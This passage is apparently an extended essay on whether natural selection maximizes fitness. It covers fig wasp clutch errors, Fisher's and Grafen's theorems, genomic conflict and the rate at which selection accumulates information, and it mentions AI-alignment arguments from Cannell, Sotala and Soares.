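Competition for space accounts for the smaller clutches. The excess of sons is a mistake, and it has two causes when the pollinator shares a fig with *C. galili*. She lays sons first, so crowding mainly reduces the number of daughters. She also lays extra sons, as if *C. galili* were a rival of her own species. She may be unable to tell the two species apart, because much of her antennae breaks off when she enters the fig.

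The two *Ceratosolen* species have met in these figs for at least 750 generations and probably far longer. They share about 15% of the pollinator's figs, and the pollinator population is at least in the millions. Greeff and colleagues conclude that weak selection cannot explain the mistake. A rough calculation supports them. A 12% loss in 15% of figs averages just under 2% overall, and Greeff and Kjellberg estimate that selection in fig wasps should be able to remove disadvantages as small as 0.01%.

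Greeff and colleagues attribute this to the pollinator's use of one simple laying procedure whether it is alone, sharing with its own species or sharing with others. Improving the procedure for one case makes it worse for another. They apply a similar explanation to *Pegoscapus gemellus*, a wasp whose apparent skill at adjusting to other mothers had counted as evidence of precise adaptation. It turned out to be two species that look alike, so some of the apparent adjustment was probably a response to wasps of the other species.

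The experiment is small, and its estimates of lost fitness assume that the lone pollinators behaved perfectly. It also doesn't rule out one version of the weak-selection view. Selection can only spread variants that exist, and perhaps no mutation has ever allowed a wasp with broken antennae to recognize a stranger. But the result counts against the idea that a large population and plenty of time are enough to remove a harmful error. It also shows that an animal can fall into something much like an evolutionary trap without any recent change in its environment.

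### Cannell's argument from human numbers

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell, who writes about artificial intelligence, argues against judging evolution's success by the individual behavior described above. He was replying to people who cite human evolution as a warning about AI because evolution selected for reproduction, yet humans use condoms. He proposes judging evolution by its own measure, which he takes to be roughly the number of copies of human genes, and writes that "all that matters is the score". Cannell estimates that humans, with a population of about eight billion, score more than ten thousand times higher than a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that died out, and we do not.

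Commenters replied that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whatever happens to the total. Cannell answered that humans are a success on any reasonable measure. Even if he is right, a large population does not show that humans are disposed to increase their numbers. One commenter noted that cattle exceed humans in total body mass. This is because people breed them for food, and it does not suggest that cattle are unusually good at pursuing descendants.

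The growth in human numbers has a similar explanation, except that people brought it about themselves. They wanted food and wanted their children to live. Farming fed more people, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, and the population grew as a result. To find out whether people are disposed to increase their numbers, we have to look at what they do when they could increase them further by giving up other things they value. People in the Uppsala cohort could have done this, and they had 1.7 children on average.

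Cannell is right, however, that a species of adaptation-executors need not do badly by the standard of fitness, even after enormous changes in its way of life. Human numbers grew most while people were leaving the conditions of their ancestors behind, so their inherited desires must have continued to promote survival and reproduction across a very wide range of new conditions. Anyone who argues from beer bottles and condoms that inherited goals fail as soon as the environment changes has to explain that growth. Cannell also notes that some forms of contraception are thousands of years old, and human numbers continued to rise for most of that time.

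He also observes that some people consciously want descendants, and that any genes behind that wish would spread if other motives too often failed to produce children. Selection would be expected to respond to low fertility in this way if the differences between people are partly genetic. But it would act over many generations by changing who is born, without making anyone now alive want a larger family.

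## Whether natural selection maximizes any one quantity

Cannell counts human genes to argue that evolution succeeded, and his opponents point to small families to argue that it failed. Both sides assume that natural selection optimizes for something fixed, but biologists have disagreed about that for most of a century. If selection has no fixed target, the failure of organisms to maximize fitness may be weak evidence about what strong optimization does.

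Researchers who study animal behaviour usually assume that selection maximizes fitness, but population geneticists, who calculate how gene frequencies change, mostly doubt it. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2015) distinguishes four versions of the claim. They differ in whose fitness they concern and in whether they describe where a population settles or which way it moves.

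| | Where a population settles | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | It is stable exactly when average fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises average fitness |
| Individual fitness | It is stable exactly when every organism does the best it can for its own fitness | Selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

The claims about average fitness go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 pictured a population climbing a landscape whose height represents average fitness. Researchers who study behaviour mostly rely on the claims about individuals instead.

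### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which states that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread around its average and cannot be negative, so many readers concluded that selection never lowers average fitness. Wright saw the theorem as support for his landscape. Fisher objected strongly to that reading, but his presentation was obscure.

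For a population with separate generations, the theorem is:

partial change in *W̄* = *V*/*W̄*

Here *W̄* is average fitness and *V* is the additive genetic variance in fitness. Fisher gave each gene variant a score, its "average effect", and predicted each individual's fitness from the sum of the scores of the variants it carries. He used least squares to choose the scores that predict fitness most accurately. *V* is the variance of these predictions.

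George Price proposed the modern reading of Fisher's fundamental theorem in 1972, and Warren Ewens later brought it into mainstream population genetics. On this reading, the theorem gives the "partial" change in average fitness, meaning the change that would occur if gene frequencies changed as they actually do but every variant kept its old average effect.

The proof is short for an asexual population, in which offspring copy a single parent. Suppose type *i* makes up a fraction *pᵢ* of the population and each of its members leaves *wᵢ* offspring. Its fraction in the next generation is *pᵢwᵢ*/*W̄*, where *W̄* is the average number of offspring. If every type kept leaving the same number of offspring, the new average would be Σ*pᵢwᵢ*²/*W̄*. Subtracting the old average gives (Σ*pᵢwᵢ*² − *W̄*²)/*W̄*, and the numerator is the variance in fitness. The proof needs no assumption about the environment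 because it holds each type's fitness constant by definition. In a real population those fitnesses can fall, which can lower the average.

### How selection can lower average fitness

In a hypothetical asexual population, members meet in random pairs. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator leaves none and the defector leaves 5.

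If a fraction *p* of the population cooperates, a cooperator leaves 3*p* offspring on average and a defector leaves 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defectors therefore always leave more offspring, by 1 + *p*. So once a mutation produces a defector, its descendants will take over unless bad luck removes them early. As they spread, average fitness, which is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², falls steadily from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does.

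Fisher's theorem holds in every generation, even as average fitness falls. When half the population cooperates, cooperators leave 1.5 offspring and defectors leave 3, so the average is 2.25 and the variance is 0.5625. The theorem gives a partial change of 0.5625/2.25, a rise of 0.25. In the next generation, only a third of the population cooperates. If the two types still left 1.5 and 3 offspring, the average would be 2.5. But both types now meet fewer cooperators, so cooperators leave 1 offspring and defectors about 2.33, and the true average is 1.89.

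Some theorists have equated the partial change with the part of the change that selection causes. Selection would then always push average fitness up, and any decrease would come from something else. Birch rejects this. In the example, selection lowered everyone's fitness by making defectors more common. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested a more careful version, in which the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the mix of genes in the population. Birch replies that selection always changes this mix, so it cannot act in an environment that is constant in this sense.

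Fitness is frequency-dependent when it depends on how common different types are. This is widespread, and one of the oldest examples is the ratio of sons to daughters. *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* recounts Fisher's explanation of why so many species have equal numbers of each. Every child has one father and one mother, so when one sex is scarce, parents who produce more of it have more grandchildren. In a species whose males do nothing but mate, a population with one male for every ten females could produce far more young than one with equal numbers, but selection still brings the ratio back to one to one.

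*Frequency dependence 3.0* concludes that in most realistic models, evolution does not maximize any quantity. Average fitness can fall even without frequency dependence. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a model with two interacting genes in which average fitness falls because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations that worked well in the parents. Selection can spread a gene that helps its current carriers, regardless of how it will affect offspring who inherit it in new combinations.

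This does little to answer the claim that organisms fail to maximize fitness, because that claim is about individuals. In the example, a creature that wanted as many offspring as possible and understood the game would defect. A population of such creatures would therefore end up at an average of 1, just as a population of mindless ones would.

The example does undermine Cannell's measure of success, because selection can spread a gene that leaves its species with fewer gene copies in total. The choice of what to count is also arbitrary. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that a tiny ocean bacterium, *Pelagibacter communis*, ranks first by number of individuals, with about 10²⁸, while trees rank first by mass, and algae and grasses by energy flow.

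### Formal Darwinism

Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has worked since the late 1990s to justify the claims about individuals. His project, Formal Darwinism, connects the mathematics of gene frequencies to the mathematics economists use for rational choice.

The genetic side is an equation that Price published in 1970. Let *w* be an individual's number of offspring and *p* the frequency of a gene variant within that individual, which is 0, a half or 1 for an animal with two copies of each gene. If parents pass on their genes without bias, the variant's average frequency changes by Cov(*w*, *p*)/*w̄*, where *w̄* is the average number of offspring. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the variant tend to have more offspring. The economic side is a set of options, here an organism's possible forms or behaviours, and a quantity for the organism to maximize by choosing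 among them.

Grafen connects the two sides with a pair of conditions. There is "scope for selection" if individuals differ in fitness in a way that some gene, real or hypothetical, could track. There is "potential for positive selection" if some available option would spread if it appeared. He then proves four links:

1. If every individual does the best it can, there is neither scope nor potential.
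2. If all individuals do equally badly, there is no scope, but there is potential.
3. If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope, and every gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual is doing the best it can.

The proofs assume no mutation, that each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an equal chance of reaching the offspring, and that all individuals face the same problem. Grafen's 2002 version also left out social behaviour, which he added in 2006 by making inclusive fitness the quantity that individuals maximize.

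The proofs did not cover frequency dependence, which is a large omission. The links require an organism's fitness to depend only on its own behavior, but in the example above a cooperator may leave 3 offspring or none depending on its partner. To get around this problem, Andy Gardner and John Welch proposed in 2011 that the present make-up of the population be counted as part of the environment, so that the question becomes which option is best given what everyone else is doing. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* recommends a similar approach, in which a strategy is stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative spreads faster. Defection passes this test because a lone cooperator among defectors leaves no offspring, while a defector leaves one.

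This repair is reasonable, and biologists already use it successfully. They derived the sex-ratio formula for fig wasps by asking when no mother could gain by departing from what the others do. But on this account, the quantity that individuals maximize can change from one generation to the next. An option that was best in the last generation may no longer be best because others have adopted it. Birch thinks this may be unavoidable when fitness depends on what others do.

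### Sickle cells and streetcars

Birch's other main objection is that Grafen's links do not describe where populations settle. Sickle-cell anaemia shows why. A person with one copy of the sickle variant of a blood gene has some protection against malaria. Someone with two copies has a severe disease, and someone with none lacks this protection.

Suppose that people with no copies of the sickle-cell variant lose 10% of their fitness to malaria, and people with two copies lose 80% to sickle-cell disease. The variant's frequency will settle at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or one ninth. About 79% of people will then have no copies, 20% will have one and 1% will have two, so only a fifth of the population will have the fittest genotype. Fisher's additive variance is zero at this point, despite large differences in fitness between people, because the two variants do equally well on average. There is still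 scope for selection in Grafen's sense, since a hypothetical gene could be more common in people with one copy.

If everyone instead had exactly one copy, everyone would have the best blood, and there would be neither scope nor potential for selection. But half of their children would inherit either two copies or none. A population can therefore be about to change even though everyone in it is doing as well as possible, and it can be stable even though most people are doing worse than that.

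In 1996, the biologist Peter Hammerstein defended maximization in a different way, with what he called the streetcar theory. A population is like a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before the end of the line. The details of inheritance determine the temporary stops, such as the sickle-cell balance. A new mutation that protected against malaria without causing disease, whether a person had one copy or two, would set the population moving again. At the final stop, no feasible mutant can do better, so every individual is doing the best it can given what the others do.

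The theory shows how the mechanics of inheritance can delay good design without preventing it forever. It requires the right mutation to appear and the environment to stay much the same until then. Mathematics alone cannot settle whether natural populations have had enough mutations and time, which is a question about the strength of selection. Birch notes that Grafen cannot use Hammerstein's argument because Grafen's framework assumes that there are no mutations.

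Birch also objects that Grafen's links do not show whether improvements accumulate. The links hold equally in a population that cycles, as when three types are related like rock, paper and scissors and each spreads at the expense of another. He concludes that no theorem yet shows that selection maximizes any quantity in general, and recommends looking for the particular conditions under which it does maximize fitness. If a trait is close to the optimum, that is evidence that those conditions held in its past. Okasha similarly argues in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* that the case for treating organisms as well adapted has to rest on evidence.

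In *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), his response to a set of commentaries, Grafen admitted some overselling but firmly rejected all claims of serious technical error. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a later contribution to the project, extends the mathematics to fluctuating populations but does not prove that individuals maximize fitness. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that proving maximization in a fully general model raises technical difficulties, but argue that biologists who study social behaviour could hardly do without the idea.

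Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, disputes what the theory was meant to achieve. He argues that Fisher's theorem matters because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and maximizing its fitness as the agenda. The theorem does not have to show that any organism succeeds. In his view, biologists use the idea of an optimum to generate testable predictions, knowing that no trait is ever exactly at its optimum, much as physicists use perfectly straight lines.

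This is a good defence of a research method, and the fig wasp studies support it. It helps less here, because a method can predict what wasps do in familiar figs without showing that a wasp has anything like a goal. The sickle-cell case weakens the inference about agency only slightly. It shows that organisms can fall short of the optimum because sexual reproduction breaks up good combinations of genes, which an optimizer would preserve if it copied its best design whole. But an animal with imperfect blood could still pursue a single goal with complete consistency.

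### Conflict within the genome

To speak of an individual's fitness is to assume that all the genes in its body benefit from the same behaviour. This is mostly true, because nearly all of an animal's genes leave its body in the same eggs or sperm, with equal chances, so anything that produces more offspring helps them all. But genes that reach the next generation by different routes can conflict.

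Flowering plants provide a clear case. Most of a plant's genes are in the nucleus of its cells and travel in both seeds and pollen. A few are in the mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy, and these usually travel only in seeds. Suppose a plant produces 10 seeds and its pollen fathers 10 more on other plants. A mitochondrial mutation then stops the plant from making pollen, and the plant uses the saved resources to produce 12 seeds. The mitochondrial genes now reach 12 offspring instead of 10, so the mutation spreads. A given copy of a nuclear gene has an even chance of reaching each offspring, so the expected number of offspring that inherit it falls from 10 to 6. Selection therefore also favours nuclear genes that restore the pollen, and plant breeders know of many such genes.

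Making pollen is good for one set of the plant's genes but not the other, and the plant has no third interest that could settle the matter. According to Robert Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha holds that an organism counts as agent-like only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to the single goal of enhancing its fitness. Male sterility breaks that unity, so we can describe it as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant.

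The same thing can happen within the nucleus. Gardner cites the biologist David Haig's observation that what benefits the genes an offspring gets from its father can harm those it gets from its mother. Suppose a mother has each of her young by a different father, and one of the young can gain the equivalent of 1 offspring by demanding extra food, while its half-siblings lose the equivalent of 3. Its father's genes are not in those half-siblings, so they gain from the demand. Each gene from its mother has a one-half chance of being in any half-sibling, so it loses 1.5 for every 1 it gains. Hamilton's rule for the whole animal uses a relatedness of a quarter, which makes the weighted loss 0.75, less than the gain of 1, and so favours the demand. Some mammalian genes are active only when they come from one parent, so this conflict can affect how animals develop.

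Where such conflicts exist, they considerably weaken the inference about agency. The incoherence of a plant that partly suppresses its own pollen comes from two strong, opposing selection pressures, so it is not evidence about what one strong pressure would produce.

But conflicts of this kind explain only a small part of the evidence. Okasha himself regards organisms as the best examples of unified biological agents. Wilson adds that unity comes in degrees, and that people whose motives conflict still count as agents. More importantly, most of the failures that began this discussion show no sign of a conflict between genes. The taste for sugar, for example, presumably used to help all of a person's genes and now harms them all.

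### Is fitness a target or a measure?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and artificial intelligence, argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that human evolution never optimized for any one thing. He was responding to people who treat human evolution as a case in which optimizing for one thing produced creatures who want something else.

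Sotala points out that selection can favour a trait at one time and its opposite at another. Pale peppered moths were well hidden from birds in England until soot blackened the cities. Dark moths then became common, and when the air cleared the pale ones came back. He also takes an example from a textbook by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick, in which some bacteria kill their rivals by producing a toxin together with an antidote. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin is a waste of energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless, so selection removes it too. This leaves the population defenceless, and producing the toxin becomes advantageous again.

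Sotala then imagines breeding moths himself. He starts with 100 moths in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the pale variant, and breeds all of the palest moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the pale variant leaves 45 copies for every one it had before and the dark variant leaves 32.5. The pale variant's share rises to 67.5%. Sotala was selecting for paleness, and the figures of 45 and 32.5 only measure how strongly he did so. He argues that it would be odd to say he was optimizing the moths for fitness. The calculation would be the same if birds had done the selecting, so he thinks it is equally misleading to say that nature optimizes for fitness.

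On this view, selection gave people desires for sex, for children and for their children's welfare, along with many desires that have little to do with children. It also gave them ways of weighing these desires according to circumstances. Sotala notes that foragers generally want fewer children than farmers, because forager children are a burden for longer. Some foraging societies limited family size by infanticide. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and researchers recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia. Small modern families may therefore come from the same weighing of desires under modern conditions.

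One commenter replied that the breeder differs from the birds because the breeder can pick either colour, and that choice determines fitness. In the wild, the surroundings change first, and then whichever colour helps moths survive and reproduce spreads. So survival and reproduction come closer to being the objective than any colour does. The same commenter compared evolution to the training of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Training may reward a tactic against weak opponents and stop rewarding it against strong ones, but the objective is still to win. Sotala answered that the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded first for winning and then for losing.

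The commenter's argument seems stronger to me. Someone who knows that selection favours whatever reproduces best, and who knows how birds hunt, can predict that soot will make dark moths common and that clean air will reverse the change. Knowing only that selection favoured dark moths last century isn't enough to make either prediction. Fitness is therefore useful for describing selection in the same way that a goal is useful for describing an agent, because it lets us predict results as conditions change. This requires an independent way to work out what helps an organism reproduce, since "selection favours the fittest" is otherwise a tautology.

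Another commenter objected to Sotala's account of human families, arguing that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through the effort and danger of pregnancy. The commenter added that a man today could have hundreds of children by donating sperm, with very little effort, yet almost no one does. Sotala replied that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to them. That explains the behaviour well, but Tooby and Cosmides would give the same explanation.

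Sotala distinguishes two claims that he thinks people often confuse. He accepts that a desire, once it exists, keeps operating whether or not it still serves fitness, but he rejects the claim that people now do things completely unrelated to what selection favoured, since most still want children and look after them.

Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, had already accepted part of Sotala's point in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He agreed that natural selection is not coherent enough to want anything, but thought this made the situation no better. His evidence that people do not maximize fitness does not depend on any view about evolution's aims. He asks readers to imagine being offered the chance to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that more accurately calculates which places would help them reproduce. A fitness-maximizer would accept,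 but Soares expects most people would refuse.

A person who refuses the offer does not care about fitness above all, but someone with a different clear goal, such as enjoying scenery, would also refuse. Sotala's argument is strongest here. If selection acted on particular desires, comparing people with an ideal fitness-maximizer tests them against a goal they may never have had any tendency to acquire. A fairer way to test whether strong selection produces clear goals would be to check whether the desires it did produce fit together into something stable.

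Changes in what selection favours cannot, however, explain why no organism evolved to pursue fitness itself. When conditions keep changing, a fixed preference for one colour or one food is often wrong, so a creature that could work out what would leave the most descendants would have the advantage each time. The more often the direction of selection reversed, the more such a creature would have gained. Either selection was too weak to produce one, or working out the consequences for fitness was too difficult or required more resources than it was worth.

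## How strong natural selection is and how much design it can build

A creature that pursued its own fitness would need many new gene variants working together, and most of them would have helped its ancestors only slightly. So whether selection was strong enough to build such a creature depends partly on how often slightly helpful variants spread. Biologists express a variant's advantage as its selection coefficient, *s*, which is 0.01 if carriers leave 1% more offspring than non-carriers.

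### Selection and chance

Most helpful mutations disappear, because each begins as a single copy in one individual, who may die young or may by chance pass on only the other copy of the gene. Such random changes in how common a variant is are called genetic drift. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a post written for the AI safety training programme MATS, compares drift to noise in a communication channel. If selection alone would bring a variant to a frequency *q*, and the next generation has *n* copies of the gene, the actual frequency varies around *q* with a variance of *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*. The noise is therefore greater in small populations.

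Geneticists measure drift by effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. It is usually smaller than the actual population size, because some individuals leave far more offspring than others and populations sometimes crash.

In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the chance that a single new copy will eventually spread to the whole population, an outcome known as fixation. For *N* individuals with two copies of each gene, and an effective size equal to the actual one, the chance is:

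*P* = (1 − *e*^(−2*s*))/(1 − *e*^(−4*Ns*))

Here one copy of the variant gives an advantage of *s* and two copies give 2*s*. The table uses an *N* of 10,000, roughly the effective population size geneticists infer for ancestral humans.

| Advantage of one copy | Chance of fixation | Compared with a mutation that has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 396 times |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 40 times |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.012% | 2.3 times |
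| 1 in 200,000 | 0.0055% | 1.1 times |
| None | 0.005% | 1 |
| A disadvantage of 1 in 20,000 | 0.0016% | 0.3 times |

A new mutation with a 1% advantage disappears about 98 times in 100. In a population of about ten thousand, whether a mutation spreads depends almost entirely on chance if its advantage is below roughly 1 in 20,000, though selection weakens gradually rather than stopping at that threshold. Slightly harmful mutations also spread fairly often. In a population of ten million, the threshold would be a thousand times lower.

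Losing a good mutation matters less if it soon happens again, but in a small population it may not happen again soon. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in a hundred million per generation. A population of 10,000 mammals has 20,000 copies of each base, so a particular base mutates somewhere in the population about once every 5,000 generations. If any change at that base would bring a 1% advantage, it would take about 250,000 generations to get a mutation that spreads. At 25 years per generation, that is about six million years. In a population of ten million, it would take about 250 generations.

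### The cost of replacing a gene

In 1957 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane asked how much reproduction a population must forgo to replace one variant with a better one. Suppose a fraction *p* of the population has the better variant, which has a small fitness advantage *s*. Average fitness is then about *s*(1 − *p*) lower than it would be if everyone had the variant, and *p* rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*) each generation. Dividing the shortfall by the rise gives 1/*p*, and adding this up from the starting frequency *p*₀ to 1 gives a total shortfall of −ln *p*₀.

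The total reproduction lost while one variant replaces another does not depend on the strength of selection, because stronger selection completes the replacement sooner but loses more reproduction in each generation. For a variant that starts as one copy in 20,000, the total loss is about 9.9 times the output of one generation. Haldane's own calculation allowed for variants that have little effect in a single copy, and he took 30 as a typical figure. A species that can devote about a tenth of its reproduction to such replacements can complete one every 300 generations.

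Kimura used this cost to derive a limit on how much genetic information selection can accumulate. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so fixing a variant that started at a frequency of one in 20,000 adds about 14 bits. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), he showed that information accumulates in proportion to the fitness forgone. His estimate of the cost, 0.199 per generation, gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He concluded that animals have gained on the order of 10⁸ bits, or about 12 megabytes, since the start of the Cambrian period about 500 million years ago.

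The cognitive scientist Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 by counting offspring. If each pair has four young and two survive to breed, selection removes half of them, which adds at most one bit of information. With *N* offspring per pair, the limit is log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, so 16 offspring would allow three bits. Worden counts only information expressed in bodies and behaviour. For example, a species gains one bit when it goes from an even mixture of blue and brown eyes to all blue.

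Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, argues that actual rates are usually much lower than this. His example is a new sense organ that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. If it evolves in ten stages that each give a 2% advantage, each stage takes about 130 generations, so the organ gains 0.03 bits per generation. He also concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, because two million years was too short to add much.

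### Why sex may raise the limit

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

If *G* is 10,000 and the first genomes are random, individuals have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The surviving half average about 40 more good positions than the whole population. Without sex, the survivors only copy themselves, so after a few generations they are nearly identical and further gains depend on new mutations, which add about one bit per generation. With sex, recombination restores variation among the offspring, so the next round of selection can bring another large gain. MacKay found gains on the order of √*G* bits per generation, or about 10,000 bits for a genome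 with 10⁸ positions.

Worden replies that fitness must at least be a product of many contributions, not a sum. For example, cells extract energy through a chain of chemical reactions, and if one enzyme fails, the others are of little use. This does not by itself refute MacKay, because only an individual's rank matters in his model, and multiplying positive contributions gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. Worden's objection is stronger for parts that work only in particular combinations, such as nerve cells that have to connect to the right partners, because recombination can break up those combinations as easily as it creates them.

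Hledík, Barton and Tkačik explain much of the disagreement in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). They define the information supplied by selection as how much the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes with selection differ from those without it. They prove that the gain per generation is at most *kNC*, where *N* is the population size and *C* measures how much relative fitness varies. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual populations and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents.

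When half of a population reproduces equally and the other half does not reproduce, *C* is 1. Worden argues that this much selection supplies at most one bit. The new limit for a sexual population of 10,000 is 20,000 bits.

The older calculations ignored the role of chance in each variant's fate. If only carriers of a new mutation reproduce, the mutation takes over in one generation and the population gains exactly one bit per unit of cost. If selection raises the mutation's chance of fixation only slightly above the 1 in *N* that drift would give it (in a population with one copy of each gene per individual), the gain can be up to *N* bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is inefficient because much of its cost goes into making a variant spread faster, which does not change where the population ends up.

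Weak selection can therefore build more than the table of fixation chances suggests. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 genes, each under selection so weak that chance affected its fate more than selection did. Their figures imply that, at equilibrium, each gene had its better variant about two thirds of the time, compared with half the time under drift alone. This difference is small for one gene, but across all 1,000 it gave individuals about 670 better variants instead of 500. Drift alone would almost never produce 670, because the standard deviation of the number of better variants under drift is about 16. Many real traits also depend on large numbers of genes with small effects.

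Hledík and colleagues calculate that, under ideal conditions, selection could accumulate enough information in a million generations to specify a tenth of the human genome. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains. Their result is therefore an upper limit, and real rates may still be close to Worden's.

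### The 25-megabyte argument

Yudkowsky used the older limits to argue that natural selection is a weak designer. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), he accepted one bit per generation for mammals and combined it with a rule biologists call "one mutation, one death". Under this rule, a harmful mutation eventually causes about one death, whether it kills its first carrier or spreads to many individuals before killing one. He inferred that one bit of selection could maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful bases against a copying error rate of 10⁻⁸. At two bits per base, that is 25 megabytes. He thought animals had probably reached the limit long ago and had since been replacing old complexity with new.

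His own computer simulation did not support the calculation, and he added a warning to the post. A later summary on the forum LessWrong identifies the mistake. One death can remove many harmful mutations, because the individuals with the most mutations are the likeliest to die. If the worst half of a sexual population dies in each generation, selection can remove a number of mutations that grows with √*G*, where *G* is the number of bases in the genome. Copying adds *μG* mutations, where *μ* is the error rate per base. The two balance when *G* is about 1/*μ*², or 10¹⁶ bases, which is over three million times the size of the human genome.

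Yudkowsky withdrew the figure but still thought that species gain only about one bit per generation, since nobody observes them gaining thousands. He may be right about typical rates, but the mathematics doesn't rule out faster gains.

### Limits that stronger selection does not remove

Biologists often picture genotypes as points on a landscape, where height is fitness and neighbouring points are one mutation apart. Selection moves a population uphill. If the effect of each mutation depends on which other genes are present (epistasis), the landscape can have many peaks.

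Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe two extremes for a bacterium with five million DNA bases and a random starting genome. If the bases do not interact, selection eventually reaches the best possible genotype, changing about three quarters of the bases. If every base interacts with every other, the population stops after about 17 helpful mutations, at a small fitness peak close to where it began, because any single change would then lower its fitness. Real genomes lie somewhere between these extremes. But in the second case nearly all of the genome is still random, so the harm done by changing an organism is poor evidence that selection designed it well.

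Evolution may take too long to reach even a small fitness peak. In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev distinguishes easy landscapes, where populations reach a peak in a moderate number of steps, from hard ones, where the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of genes. If each additional gene doubled the steps, 100 genes would require about 10³⁰. Some hard landscapes have only one peak and a short uphill path to it from every point. A population that picks up one helpful mutation at a time can still take a vastly longer route, because several mutations may be helpful at each step and nothing distinguishes the one that starts the short path.

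On more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can reliably find any peak in a reasonable time. Kaznatcheev's earlier *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) shows that this can happen even when each gene's contribution depends on only two other genes. The result assumes that certain search problems are hard, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) describes landscapes that are hard in a more direct way, because every uphill path from some starting points is exponentially long. The genes in these landscapes interact in a narrow, chain-like network, so a computer could find the best genotype quickly by working along the chain, but a process that only moves uphill can't do that, however strong the selection.

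Kaznatcheev leaves open how common hard fitness landscapes are in nature. Stronger selection would not make them easy, because it makes each uphill step more certain but does not reduce the number of steps needed.

In other cases, small changes bring no gain in fitness for selection to build on. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. An organism's genes determine how it responds to different conditions, such as which protein it makes when certain chemicals are present. Selection compares variants only by their overall success, so it gives no information about which responses were wrong. Valiant asks which patterns of response can evolve when population size and time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

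Under simple conditions, selection can evolve the rule "respond when all of a particular set of chemicals are present", but not "respond when an odd number of them are present". If every combination of chemicals is equally common, a variant that tracks the wrong set is right exactly half the time, even when its set differs from the correct one by a single chemical, so being nearly right brings no advantage. With 50 chemicals there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets, and selection can do little better than try them at random. A learner that could examine individual cases would usually need only slightly more than 50, because each case gives it an equation to solve. Selection is too indirect to do this, because its feedback covers a whole life at once.

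### Twelve populations of bacteria

If organisms are not fitness-maximizers mainly because selection is too weak, those in very large populations should come closer. Richard Lenski began an experiment in 1988 that can help test this, using twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from one ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then run out of glucose. Each population grows to several hundred million cells, of which about five million start the next day. Researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can revive old bacteria and have them compete against their descendants.

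The bacteria were still improving long after the first few thousand generations. Biologists might once have expected them to reach an optimum by then, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution* (2019). In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, using samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They measured fitness as the ratio of two strains' growth rates when competing in the same flask.

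Earlier results had suggested two curves. One levels off at about 1.7 times the ancestor's fitness. The other rises ever more slowly but never stops:

*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

Here *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations. The formula gives a fitness of 1.37 after 5,000 generations and 1.72 after 60,000, so about half of the gain came in the first 5,000 generations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the bacteria's fitness rose by 5.1%, while the curve that levels off predicted a rise of 1.3% and the curve that keeps rising predicted 3.9%.

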